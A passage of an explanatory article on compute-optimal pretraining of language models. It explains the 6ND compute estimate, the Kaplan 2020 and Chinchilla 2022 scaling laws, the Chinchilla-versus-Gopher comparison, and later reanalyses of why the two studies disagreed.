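# Compute-optimal training and overtraining of language models: the Chinchilla result and what longer pretraining does

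## The choice between a larger model and more training text

Compute-optimal training means choosing a language model's size and the amount of text it trains on so that a fixed amount of computation yields the most accurate model. A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. With a given amount of computation, its developer can train a larger network on less text or a smaller one on more. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) at the AI company DeepMind proposed the best-known rule for this choice in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, and trained a model they named Chinchilla to test it. The rule is roughly 20 tokens, or pieces of text, for each adjustable number in the network. Many newer models have been trained on fifty times as many tokens per adjustable number. Researchers call training past the balance point overtraining, but they use the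 word for several different comparisons, not all of which give the same result.

### Parameters, tokens and loss

A model's size, N, is its number of parameters, or weights, which are the numbers adjusted during training. Chinchilla has 70 billion. Text enters the network as tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI, 2020) used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. D is the total number of tokens the network processes in training, so a passage processed twice counts twice.

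At each position in a text, the network assigns a probability to every token that might come next. In an example from the textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the model reads "So long and thanks for" and assigns 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". The loss at that position is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the actual next token. If the text continues with "all", the loss is −ln 0.44, or about 0.82. If it continues with "that", the loss is about 2.53. Training averages these losses over a large batch of text and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the average.

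Researchers judge the result by its loss on text held out of training. Some instead report perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A loss of 2.0 corresponds to a perplexity of about 7.4, roughly the uncertainty of a choice among seven equally likely tokens.

This long first stage is called pretraining. It needs no human labels, because the text itself supplies the right answer at each position. It produces a base model that predicts text well but does not reliably follow instructions. Developers then continue training on much smaller and more carefully selected material. In instruction tuning, the model trains on requests paired with good responses. In preference training, people mark which of two responses is better, and the model trains towards the one they chose. All training after pretraining is called post-training.

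Users care less about loss than about what a model can do, so developers also report scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions. MMLU, one of the most common, has four-option multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, so random guessing scores 25%. One computer-science question is what Python returns for "a" + "ab". In *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024) found that the average error over 17 benchmark tasks fell predictably as loss fell, as long as the models had trained on the same data. The error on any single task was much harder to predict.

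### Where the cost of a training run comes from

Training compute, C, is the number of floating-point operations (FLOPs) in the training run. A simple formula, derived in three steps, relates it to N and D.

1. In the forward pass, the network turns a token into a prediction. Nearly all its parameters sit in matrices, and for each token each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. That makes 2 operations per parameter, or 2N per token.
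2. In the backward pass, the training software works back from the loss through the layers to find out which way to move each weight. At every layer it computes how the loss changes with that layer's weights, and also how the loss changes with that layer's inputs, because the calculation for the layer below needs the second result. As Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* explains, each of these costs about as much as the forward pass, so the backward pass adds 4N.
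3. Changing the weights costs almost nothing by comparison, because one change serves a whole batch. For Chinchilla a batch was at least 1.5 million tokens.

The total is 6N operations per token, and over D tokens:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Kaplan and colleagues used this estimate in 2020, and *ScAn-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for methods of analysing scaling, still uses the factor of 6. The formula leaves out part of the computation for attention, the mechanism through which the prediction at one position draws on earlier positions. That part grows with the length of text the network handles at once. By the operation counts of Kaplan and colleagues, it is about 1% of the forward pass for a network as wide as Chinchilla on stretches of 1,024 tokens, but it would matter more for training on very long documents. Hoffmann and colleagues compared the estimate with a detailed count for six models between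 73 million and 6.8 billion parameters, and the detailed count was between 0.99 and 1.10 times 6ND.

The formula also depends on which parameters N includes. Kaplan and colleagues left out the embedding tables, which convert tokens into lists of numbers, while Hoffmann and colleagues counted them. The difference is small for large models but not for very small ones. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters on each token, and only those belong in the formula. Most research on compute-optimal training concerns dense models, which use all their parameters on every token.

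Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, so training it took 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (1.4 × 10¹²) = 5.88 × 10²³ FLOPs. According to Epoch AI, chips used in 2021 research papers could do about 3.7 × 10¹⁴ operations a second at half precision, and large language-model runs get perhaps 30% of that peak. At that rate, the run would take around 62,000 chip-days, or 2,000 chips for a month.

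Now suppose the developer wants a model four times as large with the same compute. Since D = C / 6N, the developer can train it on only a quarter as many tokens. The ratio of tokens to parameters, D / N = C / 6N², falls by a factor of sixteen.

| Parameters | Training tokens for 5.88 × 10²³ FLOPs | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| 35 billion | 2.8 trillion | 80 |
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |
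| 140 billion | 700 billion | 5 |
| 280 billion | 350 billion | 1.25 |

The last row is close to DeepMind's Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues treated Gopher as having the same compute budget as Chinchilla. The match is rough, since they put Gopher's compute at 5.76 × 10²³ FLOPs by one count and 6.3 × 10²³ by a more detailed one, while 6ND gives 5.0 × 10²³.

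All four rows use the same training compute, but the resulting models are not equally good. The smallest network has the least capacity, and past some point extra text does little to improve it. The largest has more capacity but is trained on too little text to set its parameters well. Plotting loss against model size for runs of equal compute gives an isoFLOP curve, which is lowest at an intermediate size. That size is compute-optimal for the budget.

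The ratio in the last column may not hold for every vocabulary, because tokens contain more characters in some vocabularies than in others. *Compute Optimal Tokenization* (2026) found that the best model size grows in proportion to the bytes of text, not the number of tokens.

### Three questions inside the word "overtraining"

Gadre and colleagues call a model overtrained if it has had more tokens per parameter than the compute-optimal ratio. The 35-billion-parameter model in the table is an example. Its loss should be higher than that of the 70-billion-parameter model for the same training compute. But a model with N parameters needs about 2N operations for each token it produces, so the smaller model takes half as much compute to run, and a developer may well choose it for that reason. Overtraining differs from overfitting, in which the loss keeps falling on the training text while it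 rises on held-out text.

People who ask whether overtraining "works" may have any of three questions in mind.

To test whether more fresh tokens help a model of fixed size, researchers hold the parameter count N constant and increase the number of training tokens D, using only new text, so compute rises in proportion to D. They usually measure held-out loss. If the loss keeps falling, the extra tokens have helped, but they may still have been a poor use of compute, because a larger model trained with the same amount might have reached a lower loss. Much confusion comes from mixing up these two comparisons, one with the same model stopped earlier and the other with a different model trained with equal compute.

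The formula 6ND counts a repeated token the same as a fresh one, so compute figures don't show how much of the training text was repeated. *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* (Huang, Dwivedi and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses two ratios, one for unique tokens per parameter and one for total tokens per parameter. A model with 1,040 total tokens per parameter might have trained once on that much distinct text, or four times on 260 tokens per parameter. Early studies could mostly ignore the distinction because most large language models had gone through their text only once, as *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) noted. The runs behind the 20:1 ratio also used less than one full pass, or epoch, over their corpus, although Chinchilla went through Wikipedia, a small part of its mixture, 3.4 times.

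A base model with better loss and benchmark scores at the end of pretraining can be worse after post-training. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, instruction-tuned checkpoints of OLMo-1B, a 1-billion-parameter model, from different points in its pretraining. The base model improved throughout pretraining, but after tuning, the checkpoint trained on 3 trillion tokens did over 2% worse on several benchmarks than the one trained on 2.3 trillion. The researchers call this catastrophic overtraining, and they also use the term when any other later change to the weights, such as storing them with fewer bits, produces the same reversal.

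Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. Fresh text could keep lowering a small model's loss long after repeated text had stopped doing so, and either gain could disappear in fine-tuning.

### Why the answers matter

Developers usually know their budget before they start and can rarely afford to train a very large model twice, so they have to choose the number of parameters (N) and training tokens (D) in advance, based on smaller experiments. Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026) distinguish three situations in *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*. If text is scarce, extra compute can only be used for more passes over it. If text is plentiful, compute is the limit and the compute-optimal balance applies. If many people will use the model, a smaller model with more training is preferable because it costs less to run. This last case is now common, and the median dense model of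 1 to 10 billion parameters in the survey by Huang and colleagues had 1,040 training tokens per parameter.

Text scarcity is becoming more pressing. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, argue that compute is growing faster than the supply of high-quality text, while the classical scaling laws assume that fresh text never runs out. (A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts loss from model size, tokens or compute.)

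Forecasters also need to know how developers split compute between model size and training text. They can often estimate a developer's compute from chip purchases or spending plans. But the same compute can train models of different sizes on different amounts of text, as the table shows, and those models can differ in quality. To project future models from future chips, forecasters have to make an assumption about tokens per parameter. If they assume the compute-optimal ratio and the estimate of it is wrong, or developers don't follow it, their projections of model size and text needs will be wrong too.

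### Kinds of evidence

Five kinds of evidence bear on these questions. The most direct is a grid of training runs, in which researchers train many models of different sizes on different numbers of tokens and record the loss. Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models this way, and Gadre and colleagues trained 104. Because the researchers control what changes, a grid can show cause and effect. Its weakness is that most of the models are far smaller than the ones developers release, so researchers have to extrapolate from a fitted curve. Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledge that they had only two comparable runs at large scale, Chinchilla and Gopher.

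Reanalysis tests whether a published conclusion would change if the parameters were counted, the curves fitted or the training scheduled differently. It sometimes includes new runs, as *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) does. Reanalysis is useful for finding out why two studies disagree, but refitting old data alone reveals little about ratios of training text to model size that nobody had tried.

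Cost calculations use a scaling law and an estimate of future use to find which model size is cheapest over the model's lifetime. They are the most direct way to choose a size, but any error in the scaling law carries over to the result, and the estimate of future use is largely a guess.

For post-training, the main evidence comes from saved checkpoints, copies of a model that its developer kept at intervals during pretraining. Researchers apply the same fine-tuning to each copy and compare the results. This takes little compute and uses real models, but developers shrink the weight updates as a run nears its end (learning-rate decay), so an early checkpoint differs from a late one in more than the amount of text. To remove this problem, Springer and colleagues trained separate models of 15 to 90 million parameters, each with its own complete decay schedule, though these models are far smaller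 than those in use.

Finally, Huang and colleagues found 257 released base models whose reports state both the parameter count and the number of training tokens. These reports are good evidence of what developers chose, at least among those who publish their figures. They are weaker evidence that the developers chose well, because nobody trained the alternatives and a developer may have had reasons unrelated to loss, such as fitting the model into a device's memory.

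## The two studies that set the balance: Kaplan 2020 and Hoffmann 2022

The standard advice on dividing compute between model size and training text comes from two studies, Kaplan et al. (January 2020) and Hoffmann et al. (March 2022), the second of which overturned the first. Both groups trained a grid of models, measured the loss and fitted power laws, in which multiplying one quantity by a given factor always multiplies the other by a fixed factor. With ten times the compute, a developer following the 2020 study would make the model 5.4 times as large and train it on 1.9 times as many tokens, while one following the 2022 study would multiply both by about 3.2.

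### Kaplan and colleagues: spend extra compute on size

Kaplan and colleagues trained on WebText2, a collection of 20.3 million web pages linked in upvoted Reddit posts. It contained about 23 billion tokens, of which they kept 660 million for testing. Their models were mostly transformers and ranged from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, not counting the embedding tables. A standard run made 250,000 weight updates with 524,288 tokens each, for a total of 131 billion tokens, or about six passes over the corpus. Even so, they saw no overfitting, except possibly in the largest models.

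They found three power laws, one for each thing that can hold a model back.

| What limits the model | Loss is proportional to | Change in loss when it doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Size, with ample text and long training | N^−0.076 | −5% |
| Distinct text, with a large model | (distinct tokens)^−0.095 | −6% |
| Training compute, with the best size for each budget | C^−0.050 | −3% |

The second row concerns the number of different tokens in the corpus, which is not the same as D. The researchers trained the same network on subsets of WebText2 from 22 million tokens upwards, stopping each run when held-out loss no longer fell. All three exponents are small, so loss falls slowly as each quantity grows. By the third law, ten times the compute lowers the loss by only 11%.

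The advice on model size comes from a fourth formula, which describes how far a model has got after S updates:

L = (6.5 × 10¹³ / N)^0.077 + (2,100 / S)^0.76

The first term is the loss a model of N parameters would reach if trained indefinitely. The second is the extra loss from stopping after S updates. The exponents differ by a factor of ten, so the extra loss shrinks quickly as updates accumulate, while the first term shrinks very slowly as the model grows. With compute fixed, more updates mean a smaller model. Kaplan and colleagues balanced the two effects and found that a developer should stop when the loss is still about 10% above its final level. They estimated that researchers usually trained to within 2%. By their formula, stopping at 10% instead would reach the same loss with 2.7 times the parameters, about an eighth of the updates and 65% less compute.

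Repeating the calculation for larger compute budgets C gives the best model size N at each. The measured trend was N ∝ C^0.73, and the formula alone gives an exponent of 0.71. Since C is proportional to N × D, the number of training tokens D grows as C^0.27. Most of that growth goes into larger batches, because a model with a lower loss can use more tokens per update without wasting them. The number of updates grows only as C^0.03. Tokens per parameter fall as C^−0.46, or by a factor of 2.9 for every tenfold increase in compute. The researchers concluded that "Big models may be more important than big data."

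Kaplan et al. also saw that the rule could not hold forever. They estimated that the distinct text needed to avoid overfitting grows as C^0.54, where C is training compute, much faster than the number of tokens an efficient run would process. With enough compute, a run would have too little text to avoid overfitting even if it never repeated any. They expected the rule to fail at roughly 10,000 petaflop-days (a petaflop-day is 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations), with a model of about a trillion parameters, and said the estimate could be off by a factor of ten either way. A year later, DeepMind's Gopher took about 6,700 petaflop-days, close to that estimated limit.

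Another caveat concerned the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update. Kaplan and colleagues trained a model of 3 million parameters with several schedules for lowering the rate and concluded that the choice hardly mattered. But they did not try higher learning rates for runs that stop well short of convergence, the kind their advice favours.

Developers mostly kept the amount of training text roughly fixed and enlarged the model. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, or 1.7 tokens per parameter. Jurassic-1, with 178 billion parameters, was also trained on 300 billion tokens, as was Gopher. Megatron-Turing NLG had 530 billion parameters and was trained on 270 billion tokens, or about 0.5 per parameter. Hoffmann and colleagues traced this practice to the 2020 scaling laws and the example of GPT-3.

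### Hoffmann and colleagues: the runs

The 2022 grid had more than 400 runs, with models of 70 million to 16 billion parameters trained on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. Most of the models had over 500 million parameters, whereas many in the 2020 study had under 100 million. The training text came from MassiveText, a corpus of about 2.35 trillion tokens of web pages, books, news and code that Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues put together for Gopher (*Scaling Language Models*, 2021).

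Hoffmann and colleagues also scheduled the learning rate differently. In a typical run it starts high and falls along a cosine curve, and the loss drops noticeably as the updates get small. If a run is planned for 130 billion tokens, its learning rate is still high after 30 billion, so its loss at that point is worse than the final loss of a run planned for 30 billion. Every model in the 2020 study had the same schedule, so the intermediate losses understated what short runs can do. In the 2022 grid, each run had a schedule matched to its own length, with the learning rate falling tenfold by the end. When the researchers deliberately planned the schedule for more than about 25% too many tokens, the final loss was clearly worse. They considered the difference in schedules one reason the two studies disagreed, but, as *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* points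 out, they did not show that it changes the scaling law.

### Three ways to find the best size

The researchers then used three methods to estimate the best model size for a given compute budget. The methods share much of their data but make different assumptions.

The first method in Hoffmann et al. (2022) fixes the model size and varies the number of training tokens. For each size from 70 million to just over 10 billion parameters, they trained four models, the longest on 16 times as many tokens as the shortest. They smoothed each loss curve and interpolated between its points to get the loss of every run at every level of compute it had passed through. At each of 1,500 levels of compute, they recorded the size and token count of the run with the lowest loss. Power laws fitted to these points gave N ∝ C^0.50 and D ∝ C^0.50, where N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens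 and C the compute. Every point lay in the last 15% of its run, as one would expect if a model reaches its lowest loss only once the learning rate has come down.

The second method uses isoFLOP curves. The researchers chose nine budgets from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ FLOPs. For each budget, they trained models of many sizes, up to 16 billion parameters, each on exactly enough tokens to use up the budget. Loss plotted against the logarithm of model size formed a U-shaped curve for every budget. They fitted a parabola to each curve and took its lowest point as the best size. They then fitted power laws through the nine lowest points and got exponents of 0.49 for N and 0.51 for D.

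This second method became the most popular. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that groups at DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek, Microsoft and Amazon have used it. It needs only simple curve fits, and any smooth curve looks like a parabola near its minimum. The match gets worse further out, so the estimate depends partly on which model sizes the researchers tried.

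The third method fits one formula to the final losses of all the runs:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

E is the loss that no model could avoid, because nobody can predict text perfectly. A / N^α is the penalty for having only N parameters, and B / D^β is the penalty for training on only D tokens. The researchers fitted the five constants to the logarithm of the measured losses, using an error measure that limited the influence of runs far from the curve. They started the search from many initial guesses to avoid settling on a poor solution. The result was E = 1.69, A = 406.4, α = 0.34, B = 410.7 and β = 0.28. As a rough guide, theory for simple two-layer networks suggests that the size penalty should shrink as N^−0.5 and the token penalty no faster than D^−0.5. Both fitted exponents were well below 0.5.

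With these constants, the best size grows as C^0.46 and the best number of tokens as C^0.54. The three methods look close when one compares only the exponents. They are further apart in what they imply for large models:

| | First method | Second method | Third method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponent for N | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.46 |
| Exponent for D | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| Best size at Gopher's budget | 67 billion | 63 billion | 40 billion |
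| Tokens per parameter, 1 billion parameters | 20 | 20 | 27 |
| Tokens per parameter, 10 billion parameters | 21 | 22 | 41 |
| Tokens per parameter, 1 trillion parameters | 21 | 27 | 94 |

The well-known figure of 20 comes from the first two methods, while the third gives a ratio that rises steadily with model size. Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the difference to two things: the third fit gives more weight to the runs with the most compute, and the best model size seemed to grow more slowly at high budgets than at low ones. When they split the first method's data into three groups by compute, each group gave a different trend. They concluded that even smaller models might be best at very large budgets. Reanalysis has since found errors in the third fit, so the high ratios it gives in the table are less reliable than they appear.

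The scaling was similar on other text. The second method gave exponents of 0.50 for both N and D on C4, a corpus of web pages, and 0.53 for N and 0.47 for D on computer code from GitHub. The largest remaining gap in the evidence is scale. The biggest budget in the isoFLOP experiments was 3 × 10²¹ FLOPs, about 1/190 of Gopher's, so every estimate at Gopher's budget is an extrapolation.

### Deriving the optimum from the fitted surface

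The third method has the advantage that the best size can be worked out with a little calculus.

1. Fixing the budget ties D to N. Since C = 6ND, D = C / 6N, and the loss becomes L = E + A / N^α + B × (6N / C)^β. It now depends on N alone.
2. As N grows, the size penalty falls and the token penalty rises. At the lowest point the two changes cancel, so the derivative of L with respect to N is zero: αA / N^(α+1) = βB × (6 / C)^β × N^(β−1).
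3. Multiplying both sides by N and putting D back in gives αA / N^α = βB / D^β.
4. Solving for N gives N* = (αA / βB)^(1/(α+β)) × (C / 6)^(β/(α+β)).
5. The tokens follow from D* = C / 6N*, which works out to (βB / αA)^(1/(α+β)) × (C / 6)^(α/(α+β)).

Step 3 means that at the best size, making the model 1% larger would lower the loss exactly as much as training on 1% more tokens. If one of the two lowered the loss more, the developer could improve the model by moving compute towards that one.

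The formula also explains why a single ratio of tokens to parameters can serve for models of very different sizes. Dividing D* by N* gives

D* / N* = (βB / αA)^(2/(α+β)) × (C / 6)^((α−β)/(α+β))

Compute affects the best ratio only through the last factor. If α and β were equal, its exponent would be zero and the best ratio would be the same at every budget. With α = 0.34 and β = 0.28 the exponent is 0.06 / 0.62, or about 0.10, so ten times the compute raises the best ratio by only 25%. Over many orders of magnitude this adds up, which is why the third method's best ratio rises from 27 tokens per parameter to 94. Under the 2020 rule the exponent was −0.46, so the ratio fell quickly as compute grew.

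Near-equal exponents make the ratio nearly constant, but whether it is close to 20 depends on A and B. Estimates of the ratio are very sensitive to small errors. For Gopher's budget, C / 6 is about 10²³, and an error of 0.005 in the power it is raised to changes the answer by 30%. The published constants, rounded to two decimal places, give a best size of 32 billion parameters for that budget, while the researchers projected 40 billion from the same fit.

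The surface can be tried on the four models from the earlier table, which all cost 5.88 × 10²³ FLOPs, the same as Chinchilla:

| Parameters | Training tokens | Size penalty | Token penalty | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 billion | 2.8 trillion | 0.106 | 0.134 | 1.930 |
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.937 |
| 140 billion | 700 billion | 0.066 | 0.198 | 1.954 |
| 280 billion | 350 billion | 0.052 | 0.241 | 1.983 |

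The largest model's higher loss comes mainly from its token penalty, which is more than four times its size penalty. Near the best size, the predicted loss changes little with model size. Halving the model from 70 to 35 billion parameters changes the predicted loss by 0.007, while going up to 280 billion raises it by 0.046. Kaplan and colleagues had found something similar with their own formula, in which a model between 0.6 and 2.2 times the best size needs at most about 20% more compute to reach the same loss. Missing the best size by a factor of two therefore makes little difference to the loss, which also makes the exact best size hard to determine by experiment.

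### Where the two rules part

The two rules do not disagree everywhere. Kaplan and colleagues gave a full formula for the best size, 1.3 billion parameters times the budget in petaflop-days to the power 0.73, where the budget is half the compute actually spent, because they assumed a batch size that doubles the minimum. Setting it beside a plain rule of 20 tokens per parameter gives the following:

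| Training compute (FLOPs) | Parameters, 2020 formula | Tokens, 2020 formula | Parameters, 20:1 rule | Tokens, 20:1 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 1.0 billion | 20 billion | 1.0 billion | 20 billion |
| 10²¹ | 4.7 billion | 36 billion | 2.9 billion | 58 billion |
| 5.76 × 10²³ (Gopher) | 485 billion | 200 billion | 69 billion | 1.4 trillion |

The two rules coincide at about a billion parameters, near the top of the range that the 2020 study covered, and diverge at larger sizes. At Gopher's compute budget, the model sizes they recommend differ by a factor of seven.

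Hoffmann and colleagues tested the middle row directly by training one model of 2.80 billion parameters and one of 4.74 billion, each with 10²¹ FLOPs and the same ratio of depth to width. The smaller model finished with the lower loss. This is the cleanest comparison of the two rules because nothing else differed between the runs, but it covers only one pair of models, at a budget where the rules still give fairly similar model sizes. Unlike the 2020 study, it also matched the learning-rate schedule to the length of each run.

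### Chinchilla against Gopher

For a large-scale test, the DeepMind team estimated the best model size for Gopher's compute budget. Their methods gave answers between 40 and 70 billion parameters. They chose 70 billion partly because the supply of text was limited. A model of 40 billion parameters would have needed about 2.4 trillion tokens, roughly the whole of MassiveText. Chinchilla, the 70-billion-parameter model, trained on 1.4 trillion tokens and already went through the main web-page portion 1.24 times.

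| Test | Chinchilla (70 billion) | Gopher (280 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, questions on 57 subjects | 67.6% | 60.0% |
| BIG-bench, 62 varied tasks | 65.1% | 54.4% |
| RACE-h, reading comprehension from exams | 82.3% | 71.6% |
| LAMBADA, predicting the last word of a passage | 77.4% | 74.5% |
| TriviaQA, trivia without example answers | 67.0% | 52.8% |
| Natural Questions, with 64 example answers | 35.5% | 28.2% |
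| Winogrande, working out what a pronoun refers to | 74.9% | 70.1% |
| HellaSwag, choosing a sensible continuation | 80.8% | 79.2% |
| PIQA, everyday physical reasoning | 81.8% | 81.8% |

Chinchilla did better on 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects and worse on four: college mathematics, econometrics, formal logic and moral scenarios. On BIG-bench it did worse on four of 62 tasks. Its MMLU score also beat the 63.4% that skilled forecasters had predicted for the best model in June 2023, more than a year later. The gains were largest on tasks that require recalling facts or reading closely, and smallest on common-sense tests such as HellaSwag and PIQA.

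Chinchilla also predicted text better than Gopher on all 19 parts of the Pile, a public collection of text for testing language models. On Wikitext103, a set of Wikipedia articles, its perplexity was 7.16 against Gopher's 7.75, a difference of about 0.08 in loss. Hoffmann and colleagues advised caution about these results because Chinchilla was trained on more than four times as much text, so its training data was more likely to include some of the test passages. They put more weight on MMLU, BIG-bench and the question-answering tests, where they thought such overlap was less of a concern.

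### What one comparison can settle

The comparison shows that at this compute budget, a model with 20 tokens per parameter can perform much better than one with about 1. It doesn't establish 20 as the best ratio, because the study included no 40-billion- or 140-billion-parameter model trained with the same compute, and Chinchilla was a single run. On the fitted surface, ratios from about 20 to 80 give nearly the same loss.

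Chinchilla differed from Gopher in more than size and text. Hoffmann and colleagues trained it with AdamW, a newer version of the algorithm that updates the weights, and kept a more precise copy of the weights during training. They also slightly changed the vocabulary and the mixture of text. In a test on a model of 680 million parameters, the new training recipe clearly beat Gopher's at the same size and number of tokens. Some of Chinchilla's lead therefore probably comes from better training methods.

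The compute budgets also matched only roughly: by the formula 6ND, Chinchilla took 17% more compute than Gopher. According to the fitted surface, training Gopher on enough extra text to use the same compute would have lowered its loss by about 0.011, roughly a fifth of the predicted gap between the two models. Rae and colleagues reported a higher compute figure for Gopher, but theirs included recomputing intermediate results that did not fit in the chips' memory. They say this adds a third to the compute used in training, but it adds nothing to what the model learns.

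All of these differences favour Chinchilla, so the test overstates the benefit of rebalancing alone. They are unlikely to explain Chinchilla's whole advantage, because the 400 smaller runs, which did not differ in these ways, also favoured smaller models trained on more text, and the gaps on tests such as BIG-bench are large. There is good evidence that Gopher and its contemporaries were trained on too little text for their size, but much weaker evidence on whether the best model for that compute budget had 40, 70 or 100 billion parameters.

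Gopher is also an imperfect stand-in for the 2020 advice, because it was smaller than Kaplan and colleagues recommended. Their formula gives 485 billion parameters for Gopher's training budget. Chinchilla's better performance still counts against the advice, because Gopher's size lies between the two recommendations and the smaller model did better. However, Hoffmann and colleagues did not train a 485-billion-parameter model.

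A larger compute budget can make up for a poor balance between parameters and tokens. Soon after Chinchilla, Google released PaLM, which had 540 billion parameters and 768 billion training tokens, or 1.4 per parameter. It used about five times Chinchilla's compute and did better on a range of tasks. *An empirical analysis of compute-optimal large language model training* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022), a summary of the research on DeepMind's website, says that their methods predict this result and that the best use of PaLM's budget would have been a model of 140 billion parameters trained on 3 trillion tokens. On the fitted surface, PaLM's loss is 1.925, just below Chinchilla's 1.937, and the 140-billion-parameter model's loss is 1.888.

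Both studies minimise pretraining loss for a given amount of training compute. Neither objective includes the cost of running the model once people use it, or what happens to the model in post-training. Chinchilla was cheaper to run than Gopher, but this was a welcome side effect. Czech and colleagues report that developers still often train the largest models of a family near the compute-optimal balance, but usually overtrain the small and medium ones deliberately.

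## Reanalysis: why the two studies disagreed and how firm the 20:1 ratio is

In 2024, two groups tested Hoffmann and colleagues' suspicion about the learning-rate schedule, and it did not hold up. Most of the gap between the two studies came from how Kaplan and colleagues counted parameters and trained their smallest models. Other researchers have since re-examined the 2022 study, and its main rule has held up better than its exact numbers.

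### The parameters that the 2020 study left out

The embedding table that Kaplan and colleagues left out of N has one row of numbers for every token in the vocabulary, and their models used it twice. Looking up the row for an incoming token takes very little compute, but to score every possible next token at the end, the network multiplies its result by the whole table. Since Kaplan and colleagues took training compute to be 6ND, they left out the compute for that multiplication as well.

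The table grows in proportion to the network's width, while the rest grows roughly as the cube of the width, because developers make wider networks deeper too. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, fitted this relationship to the models in the 2022 grid. They put the table at about 47,500 times the cube root of the number of other parameters, which gives the following shares:

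| Parameters outside the table | Table's share of all parameters |
|---|---|
| 1 million | 83% |
| 10 million | 51% |
| 100 million | 18% |
| 1 billion | 5% |
| 70 billion | 0.3% |

Many of the models in the 2020 study were in the upper rows. By this formula, a model with 1 million parameters outside the embedding table has 5.7 million in total. Doubling the total quadruples the part outside the embedding table, to about 4 million. So a researcher who counts only that part will find that the best model size grows much faster with compute than it does when all parameters are counted.

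To find out how much faster the best model size grows with compute when the embedding table is left out, Pearce and Song used the loss surface from the 2022 study to simulate training curves for 20 models of 790 to 1.58 billion parameters. Without the table, the best size grew as C^0.74 with Hoffmann and colleagues' constants and as C^0.78 with corrected ones. Kaplan and colleagues had reported an exponent of 0.73. The simulation assumes that the surface holds for models thousands of times smaller than any in the 2022 grid, so Pearce and Song also trained five models of 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters on a corpus of books. The same runs gave an exponent of 0.49 when every parameter was counted and 0.74 when the table was left out.

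They also tried several learning-rate schedules on these small models. The exponent stayed between 0.46 and 0.49 whether or not they lowered the rate during the run, as long as they chose a good learning rate for each model.

### Warmup and tuning

Porian, Wortsman and colleagues ran a larger test for *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, with more than 900 runs and models of 5 million to 901 million parameters. They reproduced the 2020 result on two web corpora, then corrected the suspected faults one at a time. They started from an exponent of 0.88, the value Kaplan and colleagues measured before adjusting for batch size, which lowered it to 0.73.

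| Setup | Exponent for model size, OpenWebText2 | Exponent for model size, RefinedWeb | Best tokens per parameter across budgets, RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in the 2020 study | 0.86 | 0.84 | 8 to 1,536 |
| Output step counted | 0.70 | 0.71 | 9 to 232 |
| Shorter warmup as well | 0.60 | 0.60 | 7 to 50 |
| Learning-rate decay matched to each run as well | 0.57 | 0.57 | 10 to 39 |
| Batch size and learning rate tuned for each model size, no decay | 0.52 | 0.50 | 14 to 16 |

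The second fault was the warmup, the opening stretch of a run, when the learning rate rises gradually from zero. Kaplan and colleagues gave every model a warmup of 3,000 updates, or 1.57 billion tokens. For the smallest models, that was as long as the entire optimal run, so they needed extra tokens to get past it. This inflated the optimal token count at small compute budgets, so as compute grew, the token count seemed to rise slowly and the model size quickly. Porian and colleagues cut the warmup to one token per parameter.

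Batch size caused a similar problem. With batches as large as those in the 2020 study, a small model on a small budget gets only a few hundred updates, too few to train it well. Smaller batches and suitable learning rates removed the remaining gap. The final exponent matched 0.5, and the predicted best model size at Chinchilla's budget came within 15% of Chinchilla's size.

Matching the decay schedule to each run changed the exponent by only 0.03. It lowered the loss, by more at larger budgets, but barely changed which model size was best. The schedule therefore did not cause the difference between the two scaling laws.

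The two explanations are compatible. Counting the output step accounts for 40% to 50% of the total drop in the exponent, although the shares depend somewhat on the order of the corrections. When Porian and colleagues kept their tuned settings and put back only the first two faults, they got an exponent of 0.72, close to the adjusted 2020 figure that Pearce and Song set out to explain.

Porian and colleagues chose their batch sizes and learning rates by training models on 20 tokens per parameter, which could tilt the result towards that ratio. They estimate that the effect is small, and the settings worked about as well on the second corpus, though they had not tuned them for it. Their runs were also much smaller than Hoffmann and colleagues' largest. But all the faults they identified in Kaplan and colleagues' study matter less as models grow, because the embedding table becomes a tiny part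 of the network, the warmup becomes a tiny part of the run, and the choice of settings becomes less critical. Kaplan and colleagues would probably have found a lower exponent by the same method with larger models.

### Refitting Hoffmann and colleagues' data

The 2022 study had a puzzle of its own, because its third method gave far higher ratios for large models than the other two.

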